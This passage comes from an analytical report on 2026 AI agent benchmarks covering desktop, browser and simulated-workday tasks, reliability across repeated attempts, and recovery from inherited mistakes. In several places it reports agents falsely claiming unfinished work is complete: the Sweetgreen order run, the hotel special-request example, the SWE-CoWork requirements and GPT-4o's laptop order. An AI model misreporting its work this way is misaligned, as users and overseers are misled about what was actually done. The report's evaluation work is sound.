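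The newest models have higher partial scores. Anthropic's product page for Claude Fable 5.2, a model from November 2026, lists partial scores on a subset of OSWorld 2.1, a later version of the benchmark. Fable 5.2 scored 89.3%, Claude Opus 5.5 87.2%, Gemini 4 Carbon 81.5% and GPT-6 Astra 79.5%. OpenAI reports 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra on OSWorld 2.0, and Steel.dev identifies this as a partial score on a similar subset. Some of the apparent progress may therefore come from changes to the benchmark or to how each company ran it.

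Anthropic's page gives no completion rates, and they can't be reliably inferred from partial scores. If Fable 5.2 earned 60% of the credit on the tasks it did not complete, as Opus 5 did, a partial score of 89.3% would mean it completed about 73% of the tasks. If it earned 80% on those tasks, it would have completed only about 47%. For the previous model, Fable 5.1, Steel.dev lists a completion rate of 41.7% and a partial score of 77.9%, from a run in which Anthropic had modified the tasks and grading.

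### How much of the drop comes from strict scoring?

Under strict scoring, missed checkpoints compound as step errors do. An agent with an independent 94% chance of meeting each checkpoint would complete 69% of tasks with six checkpoints (0.94⁶) but only 19% of tasks with 27 (0.94²⁷), although its partial score would average 94% in both cases.

Opus 4.8 completed close to 19% of the tasks and earned a partial score of only 54.8%. On the tasks it did not complete, it earned an average of 43% of the credit, so its typical failure involved more than a single missed detail at the end of otherwise finished work. That average combines near misses with runs that accomplished very little. In Yuan and colleagues' analysis of agent behavior, 19% of GPT-5.5's runs and 31% of Opus 4.7's earned no credit.

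Strict scoring can account for at most 34 points of the 63-point drop in Opus 4.8's completion rate between OSWorld-Verified and OSWorld 2.0. Even with partial credit on the long tasks, its score was 29 points lower than on the short tasks, where it received no partial credit.

Completion rates are more useful than partial scores for much office work, because an expense claim with the wrong amount needs correcting even if the agent has uploaded every document. Partial scores are better for showing progress from one model to the next when the models complete very few tasks.

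### Longer tasks

Yuan and colleagues also grouped the tasks by how long they expected a person to need. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of tasks under 45 minutes. No model completed more than 10% of tasks between 137 and 163 minutes, and none completed a longer one. The researchers call task length a hard limit for current agents.

However, most of the drop occurred before tasks became very long. The leading agents scored around 80% on the original OSWorld but failed at least three quarters of the OSWorld 2.0 tasks that took under 45 minutes, so length beyond 45 minutes can explain only a small part of the gap. If step errors alone caused the drop, it would be even steeper. At a constant failure rate per minute, an agent that completes 80% of two-minute tasks would complete only 3.5% of half-hour ones.

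The score of zero on the longest tasks is also weak evidence of a limit, because the 108 tasks are split into several groups, with few in each. If the last group had 15 tasks, an agent with a true success rate of 10% would fail them all about one time in five. These results predate Opus 5, which completed far more tasks overall.

### More steps and more reasoning

A larger step budget helped some agents make progress but rarely helped them finish. With single actions, raising Opus 4.7's budget from 300 to 500 steps increased its partial score from 39.8% to 49.1%, but its completion rate only from 13.0% to 13.9%, or by one task. GPT-5.5 completed 13.0% of tasks with a budget of 150, 300 or 500 steps. It used an average of 95 steps with the largest budget, so most of its runs ended for reasons other than the step limit.

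Additional reasoning had a similar effect on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Raising its reasoning setting from medium to maximum increased its partial score from 33.9% to 41.5% but lowered the share of tasks it completed from 9.3% to 8.3%. Yuan and colleagues conclude that extra computation raises partial scores but not completion rates.

Snorkel AI's later results for Opus 5 do not fit that conclusion. The model had two scores at each effort level, and the lower one at maximum effort (31.4%) was well above the higher one at low effort (22.3%). Reasoning for longer apparently helps a strong enough model finish more tasks.

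Opus 4.8 completed 20.6% of the tasks and cost about $72 per task, while GPT-5.5 completed 13.0% and cost about $25 per task. Opus 4.8 also generated six times as much text as GPT-5.5. Its best run combined several actions in each step, making 482 tool calls in an average of 103 steps. With one action per step, it completed 18.5% of the tasks.

### Finding unstated facts and keeping them current

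Yuan and colleagues labeled each task with the kinds of difficulty it contains. They examined runs by Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and MiniMax M3 to see whether the agent overcame each difficulty, failed because of it or never reached it. Separating the last two matters because if an agent fails to log in, for example, we can't tell whether it would have noticed a later email.

Failures were concentrated in tasks where the agent had to infer unstated facts, track many items, choose between conflicting sources or respond to changes. The paper describes all of these as hidden-state problems. But the employee details in the expense task appear as soon as the agent opens the old report, unlike enterprise database side effects that produce no visible response. An agent that never opens the report has failed to plan a search. If it reads the details and later enters the wrong ones, the failure involves memory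 or context.

The published partial scores support this diagnosis only in part. On tasks with mid-task changes, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 both scored 45% to 46%, just three or four points below their overall averages. Opus 4.7 did slightly worse on tasks that required visual precision (43.9%) or editing images, video and other media (44.0%). The scores are hard to interpret because a task can have several labels. Only ten tasks have mid-task changes, which is too few to measure a small difference.

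Yuan and colleagues also write that the failures do not come from problems with basic control of the interface. Dong found that agents still make control mistakes, at least on short tasks. OSWorld-Pro divides more than 300 tasks into over 2,800 subgoals, and language models judge whether an agent has met each one. Opus 5 scored 75.7%, almost eight points below its OSWorld score. Failures by Opus 5 and other models included misplaced clicks and actions unrelated to any subgoal. A check of the final state misses these errors if the agent still reaches the right result.

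### How agents spend their effort

Yuan and colleagues divided the agents' runs into five-step windows and classified each window by what the agent was doing. Agents spent 15.5% of the windows locating things on the screen, 13.8% working out how to use a tool, 12.8% extracting information and 9.8% checking results.

Every model spent less than 7% on recovering from errors and repairing earlier work combined. Opus 4.7 spent under 2% on recovery and about 3% on repair. The researchers expect that more self-monitoring and repair would greatly improve results on long tasks.

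These percentages alone do not show that agents repair too little. An agent that makes few mistakes needs little time for repairs, and one that catches a mistake early may fix it in a single action. MiniMax M3 had the highest percentage for recovery and repair but one of the lowest completion rates. A better test is to give agents work that already contains a mistake and see whether they notice it.

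### Taking over after a mistake

*CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran this test with mistakes that agents had made themselves. The researchers combined tasks from MyPCBench, a benchmark set on a simulated personal computer, so that the result of one task became an input to the next. Six agents, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, attempted the combined workflows. For each failed run, the researchers compared the agent's work with the correct value at every step to find the action that caused the failure. Experts corrected any unrelated earlier mistakes, leaving one error in the history.

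An agent then took over 0 to 25 steps after the mistake. It received the task and the earlier history as if it had taken those steps itself, with no warning that anything was wrong. Its prompt contained at most the 20 latest screenshots, so the screen where the mistake happened was sometimes missing. The test has 2,250 such starting points from 100 tasks.

No agent noticed more than 44.0% of the mistakes at any of the six distances. The highest completion rate was 25.5%, even when a task counted as complete if one of three attempts succeeded. Kimi-K3 completed 66.9% of the original MyPCBench tasks from the start but noticed at most 18.5% of the errors in its own failed runs.

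Planning and perception errors together caused 57.3% of the failures. Some agents chose records from the wrong year, misread a quantity and used it in an order, or added events to the wrong calendar application. Many of the errors were hard to notice because they had no immediate consequence. In half of the cases that the researchers could time, at least 17 steps passed before the mistake became evident.

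In one run, a user asked for his usual order from Sweetgreen, a restaurant chain. Kimi-K3 failed to open the order history at step 3 but carried on without it. The mistake became evident only at step 43, when Kimi-K3 falsely reported that it had finished. No error message appeared, so to catch the mistake, Kimi-K3 would have needed to check whether it had found the usual order.

The low completion rates reflect more than the inherited mistake. All the starting points come from workflows that at least one agent had failed, so they are probably harder than average. The original MyPCBench tasks are also shorter than the combined ones, so Kimi-K3's 66.9% is too high a baseline. A fairer test would compare the same agent's completion rates from the same starting point with the mistake left in and with it corrected.

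Hu and colleagues also tested whether agents can learn to recover from mistakes. They gave Qwen3.5-35B-A3B unfinished runs that had gone wrong, along with hints about the error. When Qwen could not find a solution, a stronger model helped. They kept only the continuations that completed the task, removed the hints and trained Qwen on the results.

On new tasks, the trained model noticed 35.2% of inherited mistakes, up from 19.9%, and its partial score rose from 5.0% to 16.1%. When it started without inherited mistakes and had three attempts per task, it completed 24.5% of MyPCBench tasks, up from 9.2%, and 34.9% of tasks in another benchmark, Odysseys, up from 24.1%. The MyPCBench gain may partly reflect familiarity, because the researchers built the training workflows from tasks in that benchmark. The Odysseys gain is better evidence that the training helped more generally, although practice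 at completing long tasks could have contributed as much as learning to repair mistakes.

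## Simulated company workdays in late 2026: how much of the gap remains

By December 2026, the best model could complete most simulated workdays without missing a duty or breaking a rule, but most models could not. *ORGWorld* (Wong, 2026) tested 18 models on 56 simulated companies, each with a nine-hour workday. Claude Fable 5.2 solved 69.6% of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon solved 55.4%. Thirteen models solved fewer than 20%.

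### A day in a simulated company

Each company has nine business systems, 15 simulated colleagues and a handbook. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) reports that the handbook consists of 29 documents. The agent handles routine requests by following company procedures. It also runs a project that involves several departments and includes subtasks only colleagues can complete. New events arrive during the day, and the agent has to reorder its work without dropping what it has already started.

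Like the L3 workflows in WorkArena++, ORGWorld requires agents to work out their obligations themselves, but it combines many obligations in one run and adds deadlines and colleagues.

The scoring is stricter too. Software checks the business outcomes, the timing and a list of prohibited actions, and one missed duty or prohibited action fails the whole day. If a day had ten independent duties, an agent would need to get about 96% of them right to solve 69.6% of days, while one that got 85% right would solve about 20%. The large gap between the leader and most other models could therefore come from a much smaller difference in their accuracy on each duty.

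Fable 5.2's score has a standard error of about six points because the test covers only 56 simulated workdays. Its eight-day lead over Gemini 4 Carbon could be due to chance, but its lead of about 50 points over the 13 weakest models is too large to be.

Wong's solvability checks show that a perfect day is possible, but not how often an employee would have one. People completed 93.9% of the WorkArena++ workflows, but those were single assignments, and people would probably score lower if forgetting one duty meant failing the whole day. The nine hours are the length of the simulated day, not the time a person would need for the work, so they are not comparable with METR's time horizons.

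Even so, the result is a large advance on earlier company simulations. The best agent in *TheAgentCompany* (2024) completed 24% of the tasks, each of which was a single assignment. In one, the agent moves unfinished issues to the next work cycle, notifies the people responsible, runs a script that measures test coverage, uploads a report and revises it after feedback from a simulated project manager.

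### Where work with colleagues breaks down

*SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026) examines more closely which duties agents miss, a detail that a score for whole days does not show. It places the agent in a simulated software organization with 26 colleagues. The agent receives a brief handoff note and has to find the remaining requirements by asking colleagues and reading workplace records, some of which conflict. It then changes the code, and hidden tests check the result.

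The two leading models passed about 63% of the tests that the original code failed, but they completed fewer than 8% of the 101 assignments. Claude Opus 5.5 sent 93% of its first questions to the colleague responsible, yet it obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held. When a colleague put off answering, agents often did not ask again. This is a planning failure if the agent never schedules a follow-up, and a memory or context failure if it loses track of the open question.

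Missing information was only part of the problem. When Xuan gave two models, Seed Evolving and GPT-6 Astra, the complete requirements at the start, they passed about 16 percentage points more tests but did not complete more assignments. Agents also left requirements unfinished after learning about them, and 31% of the requirements they reported as done failed testing. The assignments involve programming, so the completion rate does not apply to office work, but following up on questions and checking finished work matter in both.

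A workday is also harder when an agent has many tasks at once. Microsoft's *CORPGEN advances AI agents for real work* reports that completion rates for three agent systems fell from 16.7% to 8.7% as the number of concurrent tasks rose from 12 to 46. That is about two tasks out of 12 and four out of 46, so the agents finished more work under the heavier load. A limit on how much they could do in one run may explain part of the falling rate. The tasks also depended on one another, so one delay could block several others.

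Simulated companies may still be easier to work in than real ones, because their designers decide what each one contains. *WorkWorlds* (2026) tested this with historical data from a pharmaceutical company. Two industry experts wrote eight tasks based on real events and selected the files an agent would need for each. Agents met 76.7% of the grading criteria when given an expert's selection and 68.0% when given everything an employee in that position could see. Eight tasks from one company are too few to estimate the effect in general, but the result is a reason to expect somewhat lower scores outside a simulation.

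### Browser work in 20 applications

*WebArena-Pro* tests browser use more directly. Its 300 tasks cover 20 web applications modeled on familiar products, such as a ticketing system, a team chat and a flight search. In one task, the agent reads a support ticket about dropped network connections, then summarizes the ticket and names its owner on a new page in a separate notes application. A run succeeds only if it meets every criterion within 50 browser actions.

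The table gives success rates in percent for four agents. Codex, Claude Code and OpenCode are programming harnesses, used here with added tools for controlling a browser. GenericAgent is the harness from the 2024 and 2025 ServiceNow tests, with added screenshots and functions for audio and video.

| Tasks | Codex, GPT 6.1 Sol | Claude Code, Opus 5.5 | OpenCode, Gemini 3.1 Pro | GenericAgent, Gemini 3.1 Pro |
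|---|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity (53) | 60.4 | 60.4 | 41.5 | 26.4 |
| Communication (44) | 81.8 | 72.7 | 65.9 | 27.3 |
| Analytics (16) | 62.5 | 62.5 | 50.0 | 43.8 |
| Business operations (63) | 49.2 | 57.1 | 41.3 | 20.6 |
| Design and media (98) | 64.3 | 65.3 | 50.0 | 38.8 |
| Travel (26) | 57.7 | 50.0 | 38.5 | 26.9 |
| One application (204) | 67.2 | 65.7 | 52.9 | 35.8 |
| Several applications (96) | 52.1 | 55.2 | 37.5 | 18.8 |
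| All (300) | 62.3 | 62.3 | 48.0 | 30.3 |

Business operations is the category closest to ServiceNow. It includes support tickets and customer and supplier records, along with personal finance, job applications and university courses. The two best agents each completed about half of these tasks, a lower share than they completed overall. The category has 63 tasks, so each score has a standard error of about six points. The analytics and travel scores are even less certain.

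All four agents did worse when a task involved several applications. Claude Code's completion rate fell from 65.7% on single-application tasks to 55.2%, and that of GenericAgent with the open model Gemma4 31B fell from 38.2% to 13.5%. If a task in several applications were equivalent to two independent single-application tasks, squaring the single-application rates would predict 43% for Claude Code and 14.6% for GenericAgent. Moving between applications therefore hurt Claude Code less than this simple model predicts, while GenericAgent's result was close to the prediction. The comparison is rough, because a task in two applications need not contain twice the work.

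The scores probably understate how often these agents would succeed at ordinary browser tasks, because the benchmark excludes candidate tasks that a language-model agent solved on its first attempt. The audio and video tasks also test abilities that most office workflows do not need, but they lowered the best scores only slightly. Codex and Claude Code each completed 64.3% of the tasks that required only text and images, two percentage points more than their overall rate.

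### How much the harness changes

Gemini 3.1 Pro was the only model run in both GenericAgent and OpenCode, a programming harness. It completed 30.3% of the tasks in GenericAgent and 48.0% in OpenCode, a difference far too large to be due to chance. On business operations tasks, its success rate was twice as high in OpenCode as in GenericAgent.

GenericAgent gave Gemini audio and video directly, while OpenCode gave it transcripts and still frames. This difference does not explain OpenCode's advantage, because the gap was larger on tasks with only text and images, where Gemini scored 47.5% in OpenCode and 26.2% in GenericAgent.

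Changing the model also raised scores, by up to 13 points within OpenCode, where Qwen 3.8 Max Prime scored 55.7% and Kimi 3.1 Pro 60.7%. Changing Gemini's harness raised its score by 18 points. *WebArena-Pro* warns against attributing such differences to the harness design alone. Even with the same limit of 50 browser actions, agents can read and write different amounts of text, use different tools and look at the page more or less often.

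A better harness does not have to cost more. The recorded cost for all 300 tasks was $166 for Codex with GPT 6.1 Sol (about $0.90 per completed task), $386 for Claude Code with Opus 5.5 (about $2.10), and about $800 for GenericAgent with the older Claude Opus 4.7 (about $10.50).

These results make it more likely that the 2024 harness also limited the agents' performance on ServiceNow. They do not show by how much, because GPT-4o might have used poorly a harness that helps Gemini.

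### Succeeding in all 20 attempts

An average success rate does not show whether an agent that completes a task once can do it again. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) measured this with Thinkingbox, a set of 507 business workflows in retail, travel, car insurance and two internal support departments. Each of 18 models attempted every workflow 20 times, and the harness restored the original records before each attempt.

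The agents use tools instead of a browser, and the workflows average only about six actions. In one, an employee asks to enroll in the remaining onboarding courses. The agent has to check which courses the employee already has, add only the missing ones and leave the ticket open until the employee completes them. The agent fails if it closes the ticket early, or if any other change to the records is wrong, missing or extra. Agents must also follow written company policies, and a simulated user holds back some facts until the agent asks for them.

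Li and colleagues report the usual success rate for one attempt and pass^20, the share of tasks a model completes in all 20 attempts. The last column of the table, calculated from the other two, shows how often a model succeeded on the tasks it did not complete every time.

| Model | One attempt (%) | All 20 attempts (%) | Success on the other tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5 | 47.5 | 36 |
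| Kimi-K3 | 57.4 | 17.6 | 48 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7 | 10.9 | 46 |

Opus 5 succeeded 20 times in a row on nearly half of the tasks. Its failures are concentrated in the rest, where it failed almost two attempts in three. If it had the same 66.5% chance of success on every task and each attempt were independent, it would succeed 20 times in a row on only 0.03% of tasks (0.665²⁰).

Kimi-K3's failures are spread over many more tasks. It is only nine points behind Opus 5 on a single attempt, but it succeeds on every attempt for about a third as many tasks. Qwen3.8-27B is the most uneven of the three. It completed 89.4% of tasks at least once in 20 attempts, so on more than three quarters of all tasks it succeeded on some attempts and failed on others.

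Tasks this short leave little room for errors to add up across steps or for a long history to fill the prompt. Opus 5 still failed a third of its attempts, so a task with few actions can be hard when the agent must apply detailed rules and ask for missing facts. Fable 5.2 solved more than two thirds of ORGWorld's full days, but the models and benchmarks differ, so the two scores do not show that a workday is easier.

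### What uneven reliability means for a company

The 66.5% average is a poor guide to any particular workflow. Opus 5 may complete one kind of refund every time and usually fail at another. A company can run its own workflows repeatedly on a copy of its systems, then give the agent only those it completes consistently. Far fewer of the Thinkingbox tasks would qualify with Kimi-K3 than with Opus 5.

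Twenty successes in a row are also limited evidence of reliability, because an agent that fails a task 14% of the time still has about a 5% chance of producing them. To rule out a failure rate above 1% with 95% confidence, a company would need about 300 successes in a row. Thinkingbox also repeats the same opening request with the same records, whereas the next real refund involves a different customer and perhaps a different exception to the rules. A company therefore needs to vary these details in its tests.

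Retrying helps little unless something can recognize a correct result. In an example from Microsoft, whose researchers helped develop Thinkingbox, an agent tells a hotel guest that it has recorded a special request, but the booking's special-request field is still empty. The conversation looks successful, and the hotel finds the mistake only when the guest arrives. Li and colleagues found that many failed attempts ended without an error, after the agent had made valid changes to the records. Unlike the test harness, a company cannot simply reset its records after a failed attempt, so a retry may start from data the first attempt damaged.

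Toloka, which sells AI training data and evaluations, found a similar loss of reliability on 834 private enterprise tasks. *Kimi K3 solves the task once, not five times in a row* reports that the model completed 33.4% of them in all five attempts, about half its success rate on a single attempt. Toloka's *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem* adds that failed attempts at a task tend to repeat the same mistake and that models from rival companies often fail in the same way. If so, asking a second model to check the first would miss many errors. Toloka attributes these shared failures to agents misunderstanding what a policy requires, but ambiguous policies or grading mistakes could also explain them.

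### Which claims from 2024 still hold

In mid-2024, GPT-4o completed 3.0% of the L2 workflows and none of the L3 ones, whereas Fable 5.2 now completes most workdays that combine routine duties with a longer project. GPT-5 scored 11.5% on L3 in August 2025, but ORGWorld's leading models can now usually work out their duties without someone spelling out the steps, and keep up with them as the day changes.

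Progress on other professional work has been similarly fast. In January, Vidgen and colleagues (2026) introduced APEX-Agents, with 480 tasks written by investment bankers, consultants and lawyers, and the best model completed 24.0%. By autumn, Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* listed Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 75.5% on tasks that take professionals several hours. Mercor had revised the benchmark by then, so changes to the tasks or grading may explain part of the increase.

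Most models still cannot reliably complete long office work. In ORGWorld, 13 of the 18 models failed more than four out of five simulated workdays, and Wong describes all 18 as frontier models. These models may have done many of the individual duties correctly, so they could still be useful for office work, but a company could not leave one unsupervised for a day and expect everything to be in order.

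Browser and desktop work also remains difficult for the best agents. They failed 38% of the WebArena-Pro tasks, and the top run on *OSWORLD 2.0* completed fewer than half of its workflows.

Agents also still report unfinished work as done. GPT-4o did this with its laptop order in 2024, and much more capable models made the same kind of error in SWE-CoWork when they wrongly reported requirements as complete.
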